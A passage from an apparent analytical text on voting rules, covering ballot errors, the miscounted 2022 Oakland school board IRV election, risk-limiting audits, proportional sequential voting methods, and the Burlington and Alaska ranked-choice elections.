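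If A is the status quo in the running example, B's 60 per cent is enough when up to 10 per cent of votes may be false, because the threshold is then 55 per cent. If up to 20 per cent may be false, B needs more than 60 per cent and falls short. Because this rule favours the status quo, false voters can exploit it by opposing a change. If 10 per cent of votes are false and all are against a proposal, more than 61 per cent of the real voters must support it for it to pass. Once a third of the votes are false, even unanimous support from real voters is not enough. The group also has to know the largest plausible value of *s*, which it could estimate by checking the identities behind a random sample of ballots.

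## Testing the ballot and the count for errors

Mistakes can change a result just as false votes can. Voters mismark ballots, scanners misread them and officials choose the wrong software settings. Before adopting a rule, a group should find out whether its members can fill in the ballot and follow the count, and how few mistakes would change the winner.

### What makes a rule simple

People who call a voting rule simple may mean that the ballot is easy to fill in, the winner is easy to work out, or a voter can easily foresee what her vote will do. Few rules are simple in all three ways. Under plurality, a voter marks one name and officials count the marks, but the 25 BCA voters in the running example can't tell whether to vote for B or C until they know which of the two is more likely to beat A. Approval voting is about as easy to mark and count, but each voter has to decide how many options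 to approve. Borda ballots take longer to fill in, though the count is only addition. IRV uses the same ballots but counts them in rounds, and the 16 ABC voters whose turnout elected their last choice could hardly have foreseen that result.

### How often voters mismark ballots

The main mistake on a single-mark ballot is overvoting, or marking too many candidates. On a ranked ballot, a voter can overvote by giving two candidates the same rank, but can also skip a rank or give one candidate several ranks. Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley's *Overvotes, Overranks, and Skips* (2025), listed in Ballotpedia's *Academic studies on ranked choice voting (RCV)*, measured these mistakes. In a typical ranked race, nearly one voter in 20 made at least one of them, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Study: 1 in 20 voters make ballot mistakes with ranked choice voting*. Officials could still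 count the vote despite most of these mistakes. They rejected 0.35 per cent of ballots in the first round and 0.53 per cent by the last.

Penn Today's *Ranked ‘avoid’* adds that officials rejected votes because of improper marks at nearly ten times the rate in ranked races as in single-mark races. That implies a rejection rate of about 0.05 per cent or less in single-mark races, so with ranked ballots officials would reject roughly one extra vote in every 200 to 300.

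Results from New York City suggest the opposite. In *More Choices, More Problems?*, Cormack (2023) compared the city's first ranked mayoral primary, in 2021, with two earlier single-mark elections. The average share of voided votes across the city's 65 assembly districts was 1.2 per cent in 2021, against 1.8 per cent in 2017 and 1.4 per cent in 2013. The comparison is rough, because the 2021 figure covers only overvotes while the earlier ones cover every unrecorded vote, and because the 2013 election was a general election, not a primary.

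Cormack's more worrying result is that, in 2021, districts with fewer college graduates had clearly more voided votes (a correlation of −0.73), as did poorer districts. Neither pattern appeared in the simple correlations for 2013 and 2017. Cormack estimates that a district at the 25th percentile for education lost 1.5 per cent of its votes, compared with 0.9 per cent for one at the 75th. These are averages for districts of about 130,000 people, so they don't prove that less educated voters made the mistakes.

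Such a gap would seldom change a winner. If two candidates each had 50,000 supporters, and one candidate's supporters lost 1.5 per cent of their votes while the other's lost 0.9 per cent, the difference would be 300 votes out of 100,000. But losing votes is unfair to the people who cast them whether or not the winner changes.

Research in San Francisco found similar differences. After the city first used IRV in 2004, Francis Neely and Corey Cook found more disqualifying errors in neighbourhoods with more African-American and foreign-born residents. In *Overvoting and the Equality of Voice under Instant-Runoff Voting in San Francisco*, Neely and Jason McDaniel later extended this work to other years and types of election. They also found more voided ballots in precincts with more African-American residents, but blamed complicated ballots in general more than IRV.

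Voters seem to make fewer errors with practice. *More Chances, Fewer Problems?* (2026) reports that far fewer New York votes were void in the 2025 primary than in 2021, and that the link between void votes and education had weakened but not disappeared. Scanners also help, because they can warn a voter about an overvote while she can still ask for a new ballot. Postal voters get no such warning, and in New York their ballots had more overvotes.

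The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Deficiencies in Recent Research on Ranked Choice Voting Ballot Error Rates* criticises both Cormack's study and Pettigrew and Radley's, and calls for more careful comparisons with single-choice voting. It also recommends weighing rejected ballots against the extra votes that ranking lets count directly between the top candidates, an average increase of 17 per cent by its figures. That is reasonable, since a plurality vote for a trailing candidate is valid but has no effect on the contest between the leaders. However, this comparison doesn't address the complaint that rejected ballots come disproportionately from certain neighbourhoods.

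Surveys are a less reliable guide to voter error than ballots. In 2004, 86 per cent of San Francisco polling-place voters said they understood IRV fairly or perfectly well, but New America's *The Voting Experience* warns that people who cast invalid ballots may also report understanding the system.

### When officials disagree about what a ballot means

The error rate depends partly on the local rules for reading ballots. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) describes how these rules vary. If a voter ranks A first, leaves the next three ranks blank and ranks B fifth, Alameda County in California moves B up to second place. Alaska ignores B, because it disregards everything after two consecutive blanks. If a voter puts two candidates in second place, most election offices discard those two and everyone ranked below them, while Minneapolis skips only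 that rank and continues with the next. *The Instant Runoff Voting Patchwork* (2025) points out that such differences affect how many ballots officials disqualify and whether the winner appears to have a majority.

The rules for reading mismarked ballots can affect who wins. In a 2021 council election in Portland, Maine, the software reported a tie, with 8,529 votes each for Brandon Mazer and Roberto Rodriguez. McCune recounted the electronic records under the Minneapolis rules, and Mazer won by 8,552 to 8,539. In the actual election, a hand recount put Rodriguez ahead by a handful of votes, and Mazer gave up his legal challenge. An organisation that uses ranked ballots should therefore decide how to read every kind of mismarked ballot before anyone votes.

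### Trials in French polling stations

Approval ballots avoid overvotes, since a voter may mark any number of candidates. Jean-François Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten tried them at six polling stations during the first round of France's 2002 presidential election. After casting their official votes, people could fill in an approval ballot for the same 16 candidates. More than three-quarters of voters did, and they approved about three candidates on average.

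In 2012 Antoinette Baujard and colleagues ran similar trials of *evaluative voting*, the French researchers' name for score voting, with several grading scales. Voters were able to use every scale. The scales −1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2 are mathematically equivalent, but voters treated a negative grade as something more than the lowest grade, and this affected some candidates more than others. Organisers who choose the numbers on a score ballot may therefore influence the result without knowing it.

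The trials are good evidence that ordinary voters can fill in such ballots. They are weak evidence about how voters would use them in a binding election, because the participants were volunteers and their extra ballots did not count toward the result.

### Counting at each polling station

Under plurality, Borda, approval and score voting, each polling station can count its own ballots and report one total per option. Anyone can add up the published totals, and observers at a station can check that its figures match what they saw. Condorcet rules that use only head-to-head results allow this too, but each station must report how many voters preferred each option to each other option, which makes 90 figures with ten options.

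IRV has no short summary of this kind. Suppose one station in the running example has all 40 ABC ballots, all 25 BCA ballots and five of the CBA ballots, while another has the remaining 30 CBA ballots. C has the fewest first places at the first station, but B has the fewest overall. Station staff can't know which ballots to transfer until every station has reported. To avoid waiting, they would have to report first-place totals for every set of options that might still be in the race, which is more than 5,000 figures with ten options.

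People can count IRV ballots by hand by sorting them into piles, but all stations have to agree on each elimination before they continue. Late postal ballots can delay the whole count, and a mistake in an early round can make all the later rounds wrong. Many places send electronic ballot records to a central computer, so the public can check the winner only if officials publish those records.

### How Alameda County certified the wrong winner

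In November 2022, Mike Hutchinson, Pecolia Manigo and Nick Resnick ran for a seat on Oakland's school board under IRV. The county certified Resnick as the winner on 8 December. On 28 December, the registrar admitted that the counting system "was not configured properly", according to Oakland North's *‘Guess what I just found out — I won the election’* (2023).

The Alameda County Registrar of Voters' *Ranked-Choice Voting Tally* explains that the software mishandled ballots with a blank first column. It should have moved the voter's next choice up immediately, but it suspended the ballot instead, which left 235 ballots out of the first count. Hutchinson was last in that count, so the software eliminated him and Resnick beat Manigo. When the missing ballots were included, Manigo was last, with 8,190 first-round votes to Hutchinson's 8,227 and Resnick's 10,015, according to McCune. After Manigo's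 elimination, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165. Resnick resigned, and a judge declared Hutchinson the winner in March 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *Mike Hutchinson (California)*.

FairVote, a group that campaigns for ranked voting, found the mistake by recounting the county's *cast vote records*, the anonymous electronic copies of each ballot. The county had released them only after certifying the result. Alameda Post's *County Supervisors Tighten Election Procedures* reports that Oakland's charter already required their release during the count, and that in October 2024 the county's supervisors ordered earlier publication. Alameda County's *Ranked Choice Voting Results* (2024) now states that the first round includes ballots that skip the first choice.

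This mistake could not have happened under plurality, because a plurality count has no blank ranks or eliminations. Software errors can occur under any rule, though, and here the records were accurate enough for outsiders to find the right winner. FairVote did so because it had the staff and software to repeat the count. A small organisation using IRV should make sure that someone other than the person running its election can also repeat the count.

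### How few changes would alter the result

The *margin* of a result is the fewest ballot changes that would alter it. The answer depends on what counts as one change. A voter who confuses two neighbouring options swaps them on her ballot, while a clerk who enters the wrong ballot may replace the whole ranking. In the running example, the margins are:

| Rule | Winner | Swaps of neighbours | Replaced ballots |
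|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 6 | 3 |
| IRV | C | 6 | 6 |
| Borda | B | 16 | 11 |
| Maximin | B | 16 | 11 |

Under plurality, C wins by 41 to 40 if six BCA voters swap B and C. Replacing only three ABC ballots with CBA ballots also makes C the winner, because each replacement takes a vote from A and gives one to C. Borda and maximin have larger margins here because B wins comfortably under both. Other profiles would rank the rules' margins in a different order.

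*On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments*, by Ariel Procaccia, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gal Kaminka (2007), instead measures a rule on the profile where it is most fragile. Pick a ballot at random and swap a random pair of neighbours on it. The rule's robustness is the chance that the winner stays the same, on whichever profile makes that chance lowest:

robustness = minimum over profiles of Pr(one random swap leaves the winner unchanged)

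Plurality does well by this measure. A ranking of m options has m − 1 neighbouring pairs, and only a swap of the top two can affect a plurality count. Its robustness is therefore at least (m − 2)/(m − 1), which is one-half with three options and eight-ninths with ten.

Borda's robustness is at most 1/m. With the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, every option has three points, and we can assume the tie-break favours A. Each of the six possible swaps moves a point from one option to another. A still wins only if it gains the point, which happens in two of the six cases.

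Plurality looks fragile in the running example but robust by this measure because the margin is the distance between one actual result and the edge of a tie, while robustness concerns profiles already on that edge. The measure also overstates plurality's robustness to voters' errors. It counts mistakes in the lower ranks as errors that plurality withstands, but voters can't make those mistakes if they name only one candidate on their ballots.

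IRV's margin is hard to calculate because a change in any round can affect every later round. A researcher has to consider every elimination order that ends with a different winner and find the fewest ballot changes that would produce one of them. Three options have six possible elimination orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, though search methods can rule out many at once.

The gap in the last round can therefore greatly overstate how many ballots would have to change to alter the result. In Oakland, 19 of Hutchinson's supporters could have made Resnick the winner by swapping Hutchinson and Manigo on their ballots, because Hutchinson would then have had one first place fewer than Manigo and gone out first. Hutchinson won the last round by 256 votes, so reversing that round directly would have taken 129 voters. McCune's ballot table also shows a majority cycle, in which Hutchinson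 beats Resnick, Resnick beats Manigo and Manigo beats Hutchinson by 48 votes. Maximin elects Hutchinson from the same ballots, and changing its result takes 105 swaps.

### Auditing a sample of ballots

A *risk-limiting audit* compares a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result and continues until the evidence is strong enough or the auditors have counted everything by hand. The risk limit is the highest chance that the audit accepts a wrong winner. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, describe a version for plurality that works like this when the reported result is 60 to 40 and the risk limit is 5 per cent:

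1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. Multiply the score by 1.2 if it supports the reported winner and by 0.8 if it supports the loser.
3. Accept the result if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. Otherwise draw again, or give up and count every ballot.

For IRV, auditors could check every round in this way, but that is often more work than necessary. For example, two trailing candidates may be almost tied, but the same person wins whichever of them is eliminated first. RAIRE therefore finds the set of comparisons, such as "C has more votes than B when all three are still in the race", that rules out every other winner and takes the least work to check. In almost all the real elections that Blom and colleagues examined, checking a small share of the ballots was enough if the count contained no errors.

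Their formula for the expected sample size makes it possible to compare rules. In a large electorate with the same proportions as the running example and a risk limit of 5 per cent, auditors would need about 1,800 ballots to confirm that A won under plurality, because A leads C by only 40 to 35. They would need about 370 to confirm C under IRV, where the closest comparison is 35 to 25 in the first round, and about 150 to confirm B as the Condorcet winner. Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2023) develop methods for auditing a Condorcet winner in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections*.

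*You can do RLAs for IRV* (2020) describes the first pilot of a risk-limiting audit for IRV, held in San Francisco in 2019. RAIRE needs cast vote records, so it can't check a count done by hand. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023) introduced AWAIRE, which doesn't need these records, but the original version could handle only about six candidates. *Improving the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive Audits of IRV Elections* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2024) raised the limit to 55.

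An audit of this kind would probably have caught the Oakland mistake if the auditors had applied the right rule for blank ranks. But Hutchinson and Manigo were separated by only 37 first-place votes, so the auditors would almost certainly have had to count every ballot.

### Should simplicity come before axioms?

The argument for putting simplicity first is that a confusing ballot makes some people lose their votes at every election, whereas an axiom violation may never happen. If the people who lose their votes are mostly poorer or less educated, a group may reasonably refuse to accept those losses in order to satisfy more axioms. A rule simple enough for members to count the votes themselves also makes mistakes like the one in Alameda County less likely to go undetected.

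Supporters of ranked ballots reply that plurality only moves the difficulty to where election officials can't see it. A voter who prefers B to C and C to A may help elect A by voting for B, and a ballot scanner can't detect this. In Granic's experiment, plurality voters who didn't know one another's preferences seldom elected the Condorcet winner, which can happen even when every ballot is marked correctly.

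This reply is a strong argument against plurality, but it doesn't show that a ranked ballot is worth its extra errors. Cormack suggests approval voting, which has an easy ballot and an easy count, though voters still have to decide how good a candidate must be to approve. Among ranked rules, Borda and maximin are easier than IRV to count at separate polling stations, but Borda is also the most exposed to burying.

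It seems best to treat simplicity as a minimum standard. A group can run a trial with its own members, look at who makes mistakes, and ask someone outside the organising team to repeat the count. If members mark a ranked ballot almost as reliably as a single-mark one, plurality's advantage in simplicity is too small to justify electing an option that 60 of 100 voters rank last. If many ranked ballots are still invalid after clearer instructions and a second trial, approval voting is a better fallback than plurality.

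## Using one rule for many decisions

A city may elect a mayor every four years, but a committee can use the same voting rule hundreds of times. Over that many votes, even a rare failure is likely to occur, and the same group may lose every vote.

### Rare failures add up

Suppose a rule fails in 0.39 per cent of decisions, about the rate Plassmann and Tideman estimated for IRV in large electorates. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one failure is:

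1 − (1 − 0.0039)^(number of decisions)

This gives a 4 per cent chance that at least one decision goes wrong in ten, 32 per cent in 100 and 98 per cent in 1,000. The average share of decisions that go wrong stays at 0.39 per cent.

A group that only wants to limit average harm can therefore judge the rule as it would for a single vote, but one that refuses to accept a particular kind of failure, as Felsenthal does, needs a much safer rule. To have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding that failure in 1,000 decisions, the rule can fail only about once in 20,000. Even that rule would fail many times if an AI system applied it to millions of requests.

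The formula doesn't apply if the same people bring the same opinions to every vote. If the 100 voters in the running example never change their rankings, B loses under IRV every time, however low IRV's average failure rate is.

### When the same people keep losing

People often accept a lost vote because they expect to win others. How often they win depends on the size of the group and on whether their opinions are independent. Suppose three people vote on yes-or-no proposals by simple majority, and each is equally likely to be on either side. Half the time the other two disagree, so the third voter decides. The rest of the time they agree, and she is on their side half the time, so she agrees with the result in 75 per cent of votes. With 101 voters the figure is about 54 per cent, because the other 100 are rarely tied, and her chance of losing ten votes in a row is about 1 in 2,400.

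No other threshold for passing a proposal would serve her better. Douglas Rae found this result, and Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved it. With three voters, for example, requiring unanimity would reduce her rate of agreement from 75 to 62.5 per cent. The reasoning behind the Rae–Taylor theorem has two steps:

1. However the votes split, siding with the larger group satisfies the most people. Majority rule therefore gives the highest average rate of agreement.
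2. If all voters are equally likely to be on either side, each voter's own chance of agreeing equals that average.

When blocs are permanent, the second step fails but the first still holds. Suppose 60 voters always disagree with the other 40. Over ten decisions, majority rule gives the larger bloc ten wins and the smaller bloc none, so voters agree with 60 per cent of the results on average. A proportional method would give the blocs six wins and four, and the average would fall to 52 per cent. Proportionality therefore does lower average agreement, as the theorem implies, but this gives the 40 no reason to accept majority rule once they know which bloc they are in.

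The theorem also treats every win as equally valuable. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, give an example in which blocs of 55 and 45 voters decide three issues. Each member of the larger bloc values winning them at 3, 2 and 1, and each member of the smaller bloc at 1, 2 and 3. Majority rule gives the larger bloc all three, although the third issue is worth a total of 135 to the smaller bloc and only 55 to the larger. The smaller bloc can't win that issue by trading votes, because the larger bloc already wins everything and has nothing to gain. Requiring a supermajority would only produce a stalemate.

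A single vote can also create a permanent minority if it selects a formula for later decisions. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) considers groups that agree on weights for scoring and ranking future cases. If a majority and a minority want exactly opposite weights, averaging everyone's weights produces the majority's ranking in every case.

### Letting voters save their votes

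Under *storable votes*, which Alessandra Casella devised, each voter has one regular vote per decision and a stock of bonus votes to cast whenever they like. A minority can win by concentrating its bonus votes on the issues it cares about most.

When there are two proposals and each voter has two bonus votes, a bloc of 40 in 100 is just large enough to benefit. If all 40 add both bonus votes to their regular vote on one proposal, they cast 120 votes on it. The other 60 can tie them by casting two votes each on both proposals. A majority of 61 against 39 could guarantee itself both wins. Casella and colleagues prove that even a small minority sometimes wins when there are more decisions than majority members and the stock of bonus votes is large enough.

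In an experiment with storable votes, students voted in committees split three against two. The minority would never have won under majority rule. With storable votes, it won 20 to 25 per cent of the time when members of each bloc felt equally strongly about a proposal, and about 15 per cent when strength of feeling varied within blocs. Minority members still earned less than half as much as majority members. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best possible decisions score 100, total earnings averaged two points above majority rule when bloc members felt equally strongly, and almost ten points below it when their strength of feeling varied.

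Few participants followed the optimal strategy, which is hard to calculate. But participants usually cast more votes when they had more at stake, and that was enough to bring the results close to the predictions. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2003) reported the same finding from an earlier experiment.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, use a budget of claims instead of votes. In their simplest example, two people disagree about some decisions and care either a little or a lot about each. If they make one decision at a time, both will always claim to care a lot. So the organiser links many decisions and lets each person claim a strong preference only as often as people like them really have one. Anyone who exaggerates on a minor issue has to understate her interest in a major one, which makes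 her worse off.

As the number of linked decisions grows, the share of wrong decisions approaches zero. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the original paper and confirmed that the theorem holds. But the theorem assumes that preferences are independent across people and decisions, and that the organiser knows how often people feel strongly. A company that makes many similar decisions might know this, but a new committee would have to guess.

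### Giving past losers more weight

In *perpetual voting*, which Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, voters approve options in each round, and the rule gives more weight to voters who have won less often. It needs neither bonus votes nor claims about strength of feeling. One version, Perpetual PAV, sets each voter's weight at 1/(past wins + 1), where a win is any round in which an option she approved was chosen.

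Suppose the 100 voters in the running example choose among A, B and C five times, and each approves only her favourite.

| Round | Weighted approvals for A, B, C | Winner | New weight of its supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 25, 35 | A | 1/2 |
| 2 | 20, 25, 35 | C | 1/2 |
| 3 | 20, 25, 17.5 | B | 1/2 |
| 4 | 20, 12.5, 17.5 | A | 1/3 |
| 5 | 13.3, 12.5, 17.5 | C | 1/3 |

A and C each win twice and B wins once, which is as close to 40, 35 and 25 per cent as five rounds allow. Ordinary approval voting would have elected A all five times. With permanent blocs of 60 and 40 per cent, Perpetual PAV gives the smaller bloc its proportional share of four wins in ten rounds.

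Perpetual PAV achieves proportionality here by twice electing an option that 60 voters rank last, whereas a Condorcet rule would have elected B every time. This happens only because the voters approve just their favourites. If they all approved their first two choices, B would have everyone's approval and win all five rounds.

*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) shows that Perpetual PAV doesn't protect individuals against long losing streaks. A voter who wins the first 50 rounds has a weight of 1/51 and may then lose for a very long time. Another version, Perpetual Reset, adds 1 to a voter's weight after each loss and returns it to 1 after a win. In a committee of five, nobody can then lose more than seven times in a row, but the rule isn't proportional. A small committee that worries about members giving up may still prefer Perpetual Reset.

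Perpetual PAV's proportionality is reliable only in simple cases like this one, where opinions never change and everyone approves one option. For the general case, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, use a standard that Bulteau and colleagues introduced in 2021. In an electorate of n voters, a group that shares an approved option in k rounds is entitled to ℓ favourable results if:

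group size ≥ ℓ × n/k

The 40 ABC voters, who agree in all five rounds, are entitled to two results. If they agreed in only three rounds, they would be entitled to one. The guarantee covers every possible group, so nobody has to register groups in advance.

Sequential Phragmén, which adapts a nineteenth-century Swedish method, meets this standard without using any later ballots. Each decision creates a load of 1, which the rule divides among the voters who approve the winner. It picks the option that minimizes the heaviest load on any of those voters. In the running example it elects A, C, B, A and C, as Perpetual PAV does.

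The standard has a loophole because it counts a result as favourable to a group if even one member approves it. Chandak and colleagues give an example with ten voters and ten rounds in which six voters always approve the same option. They are entitled to six results, but under Sequential Phragmén each of them approves only five. The Method of Equal Shares closes the loophole for groups that agree in every round, but it works only if the number of rounds is known in advance. It gives each voter a budget of 1, charges the number of voters divided by the number of rounds for each decision, and splits the charge among those who approve the winner. Proportional Approval Voting also protects groups that agree in only some rounds, but it compares whole sequences of results and so needs every ballot before the first decision. That could suit coalition parties negotiating a joint programme, but not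 a committee that meets monthly.

Members may also want to check afterwards that the sequence of decisions was fair. Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, show that this check is computationally harder than it is for a committee elected in one vote. Teh (2026), in *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting*, found that a stricter standard is easier to work with, because a computer can efficiently find a sequence that meets it and check whether a given sequence does.

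There is also more than one way to calculate how many results a group deserves. By the formula above, the 35 CBA voters are entitled to one of the five results, because 1.75 rounds down. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) also considers the Droop quota, which entitles a group to ℓ results if it has more than ℓ × n/(rounds + 1) members. Under this quota, the three groups in the running example are entitled to two, one and two results, which is what they received in the table.

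### What these methods cost

Any rule that compensates voters for losing gives them a reason to appear to have lost. Suppose all 100 voters would accept B in the first round, and in the second, 40 want A and 60 want C. Under Perpetual PAV, if everyone votes honestly, B wins the first round, every voter's weight falls to one-half, and C wins the second round by 30 to 20. But if the 40 who want A withhold their approval from B, B still wins with 60 approvals, those 40 voters keep their full weight, and A wins the second round by 40 to 30.

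*Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) finds that almost every rule designed for fairness across several issues allows free-riding. Under round-by-round rules, free-riding can backfire, because the extra weight can change later results in ways that leave the free-rider worse off. Under rules that choose the whole sequence at once, it is hard to calculate whether free-riding is possible. Small committees whose members can predict one another's votes should worry about it most.

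The outcome also depends on what counts as a separate decision. If the chair adds a unanimous vote before the five rounds in the table, every weight starts at one-half, and the winners become A, C, A, B and C. The third decision changes from B to A, even though everyone agreed on the added question. The group can leave unanimous votes out of the tally, but someone still has to decide whether a budget is one decision or twenty. Each round counts equally, so a minority may win its four decisions in ten on trivial matters.

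Separate decisions may also conflict. A club could approve a new hall in one round and reject the money for it in the next, especially if different groups win the two rounds. Chandak and colleagues point out that under round-by-round rules, voters can at least take earlier results into account.

Even unrelated decisions can add up to a package that most voters dislike. This problem is called Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) illustrates it with five voters and three issues.

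| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Results she agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | 1 |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | yes | yes | yes | 3 each |

Yes wins every issue by three to two, but three of the five voters disagree with most of the results and would prefer the opposite package. Majority rule still maximises average agreement, as in the first step of the Rae–Taylor argument. It produces nine of 15 possible agreements, compared with six for the opposite package. Perpetual PAV doesn't help, because it also chooses yes each time.

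According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), the paradox can't occur if the winning side averages at least three-quarters of the vote across the issues, or if every pair of voters disagrees on fewer than about 41 per cent of them.

Voting on whole packages isn't a reliable remedy, because majority preferences can form a cycle. If each voter prefers the package that matches more of her opinions, "no" to everything beats "yes" to everything by three to two, "yes" to everything beats "yes" to only the first two issues by three to two, and "yes" to only the first two issues beats "no" to everything by two to one, with two voters indifferent. The number of packages also grows quickly, with ten yes-or-no issues producing 1,024.

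## Winning and keeping public acceptance

Voters can abolish a rule that does well on all the tests described so far and keep one that does badly. So a group that wants its rule to last also needs evidence about whether people will accept it.

Acceptance can mean that people are satisfied with the winner, believe the procedure was fair, or are willing to obey a decision they voted against. In November 2026, the Republican senator Dan Sullivan lost his seat in Alaska, which uses IRV. He was willing to obey the result but did not vouch for the election. Alaska Beacon's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026) reports that he accepted the certified result but said that Alaskans "deserve confidence in the integrity of their elections" and that continuing investigations should answer the remaining questions.

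The losers' views matter most, because winners have little reason to resist. But a survey taken after the count can easily measure opinions of the winner instead of the rule. Suppose each voter in the running example calls a rule fair only if it elects her first choice. Then 40 per cent call plurality fair, 35 per cent IRV and 25 per cent Borda, so Borda looks the least legitimate even though it is the only one of the three that elects the Condorcet winner. If voters instead object only when their last choice wins, 40 per cent accept plurality, 60 per cent IRV and 100 per cent Borda.

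Researchers can separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the result by assigning people to rules at random and looking at elections in which both rules choose the same winner. Any difference in perceived fairness then comes from the rule. Comparing voters who backed the winner with those who backed a loser under a single rule shows how much the result matters. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 70 per cent in the share who call a rule fair, a study needs about 350 people per rule. A club that splits 100 members between two rules could reliably detect only a gap of about 25 points or more.

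### Rules that find a compromise

Losers may also find a result easier to accept if they lose little by it. *Voting for Compromises* (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, 2022) tested which rules produce such results in three experiments with 5,820 participants. They voted in electorates of 6, 30 or 1,200 and earned money according to which option won. In the simplest setting, each electorate had three groups of equal size. Each group had a favourite option that paid its own members 95 units and the other groups 55 or 45. A fourth option paid everyone 65. Participants saw the full table of payoffs but learned no results between rounds.

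On honest ballots, nobody ranks the equal option first, so it gets no votes under plurality and IRV eliminates it immediately. But all three groups rank it second, so it beats each group's favourite by two to one head to head. Under Borda, it gets six points from every three voters, against four for each favourite.

The experiments produced a similar pattern. Plurality very often elected an option that served one group, while approval voting and Borda favoured compromises. Many participants voted strategically, but compromises still won more often than they would have if everyone had voted honestly. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier calculated the winners under IRV and two-round runoffs from preferences that laboratory participants reported after voting. These outcomes were even more one-sided than under plurality, but the evidence is weaker because nobody voted under those two rules.

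The rules also differed in the kind of compromise they chose. Some settings included an option with a higher but unequally divided total payoff. When this option paid the three groups 90, 80 and 40, and so benefited a majority, approval voting tended to elect it. When it paid 62, 58 and 90, approval voting moved towards the equal option, which Borda favoured throughout. A group that wants compromises therefore still has to decide whether it cares more about equality or the total.

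These results count against IRV but not against ranked ballots in general, since any Condorcet rule would elect the equal option in the simplest setting if voters were honest. Every setting included a compromise by design, so the experiments don't indicate how often real electorates have one. The winning option shows how much the losers lost, but it doesn't show whether they thought the procedure was fair. The experiment on automatically generated explanations, described earlier, came closer to measuring perceived fairness because it asked participants whether a different option should have won.

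### Burlington's 2009 election

The first section used a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. In the actual first count, the Republican Kurt Wright had 2,951 votes, the Progressive mayor Bob Kiss 2,585, the Democrat Andy Montroll 2,063 and the independent Dan Smith 1,306, according to RCVis' *Burlington 2009 Mayoral Election*. Smith and the minor candidates were eliminated first, then Montroll, and Kiss beat Wright in the final round. Electorama puts their head-to-head count at 4,314 to 4,064. Kiss therefore had 48 per cent of all ballots, or 51.5 per cent excluding exhausted ballots, which ranked neither finalist.

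Montroll was the Condorcet winner. An analysis quoted in Electowiki's *2009 Burlington mayoral election* found that voters preferred him to Wright by 56 to 44 per cent and to Kiss by 54 to 46. His majority over Kiss was smaller than in the simplified version, which assumes that every voter ranks every candidate.

Burlington narrowly voted to repeal IRV in March 2010. Electowiki attributes the repeal to the surprising result, but Kiss was also facing criticism over the finances of the city's telecommunications company, so some voters may have been punishing him. The city returned to its earlier rule, which held a runoff between the top two candidates if nobody got more than 40 per cent.

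Voters may well have been angry that Montroll lost, but the rule they approved would not have elected him either. Nobody came close to 40 per cent in the first count, so Wright and Kiss would have gone to a runoff, which Kiss would have won if the same people had voted the same way. Plurality would have elected Wright, who loses head to head to both Kiss and Montroll.

*Some Analysis of the 2009 Burlington IRV Election*, by the campaign group FairVote, defended the result. It argued that IRV had avoided a spoiler effect, in which a losing candidate changes who wins, and reported that Wright had partly withdrawn his complaint. Kiss and Montroll did not split the vote and let Wright win, but Montroll would have beaten Kiss in a two-way race, so the other candidates did change the result.

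Burlington voters brought IRV back for council elections in 2021 and in 2023 backed extending it to mayoral elections. That year, Bristow-Johnson (2023), in *The Performance of Ranked Choice Voting in Burlington, Vermont*, was still telling state lawmakers that IRV had "objectively failed" in 2009, though he acknowledged that it had elected the Condorcet winner in the other 36 elections he cited. Failing to elect the Condorcet winner once evidently did not turn the city against IRV permanently.

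### Alaska's first ranked election

Alaska adopted IRV in 2020 with 50.6 per cent of the vote, according to Reason's *Alaska Keeps Ranked Choice Voting by Razor-Thin Margin* (2024). The same measure replaced party primaries with an open primary that advances the top four candidates, and it required more disclosure of political donations.

The state first used the system in August 2022, in a special election for its only US House seat. The main candidates were the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, Nick Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin. The table shows the ballots as given in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023).

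| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

Begich had the fewest first-choice votes and was eliminated. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. But Begich was the Condorcet winner. Head to head, he would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618.

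The same ballots contain two more of the failures from the first section:

- *No-show paradox.* Suppose 5,164 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had stayed home. Palin would have finished one vote behind Begich and gone out, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 82,695 to 79,451. Those voters preferred Begich to Peltola, so voting gave them a worse result.
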